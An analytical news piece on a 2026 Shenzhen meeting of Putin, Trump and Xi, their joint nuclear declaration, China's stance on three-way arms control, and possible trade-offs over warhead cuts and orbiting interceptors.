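Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of all three presidents. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, one of them about nuclear weapons. The presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits and did not mention AI.

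Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises repeated the statement in January 2022, and Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month. Washington then broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow. The promise of a dialogue is more useful than the statement because it could restore the contact the two governments lost. In AP's report, Kimball said the meeting could at best start a process that might lead to sustained talks on reducing arsenals.

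China's position is unclear. It has traditionally refused to negotiate arms control with the United States and Russia until they make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat this condition before the meeting, but the Global Times, a state newspaper, wrote afterwards that three-way negotiations were neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller.

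Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had said they would end their build-up if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. He called this "a hard thing" to do. If he meant a cut from the 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile, the United States would keep 1,700, almost three times as many as China has. It would also have far fewer to use against Chinese silos and launchers.

A cap on orbiting interceptors might be an easier concession for Washington, which may drop them from Golden Dome anyway if they cost too much. In return, China could agree not to dig more silos, a promise that satellites can check. A cap may be harder to negotiate once the first prototypes are in orbit, which could be as early as 2028.
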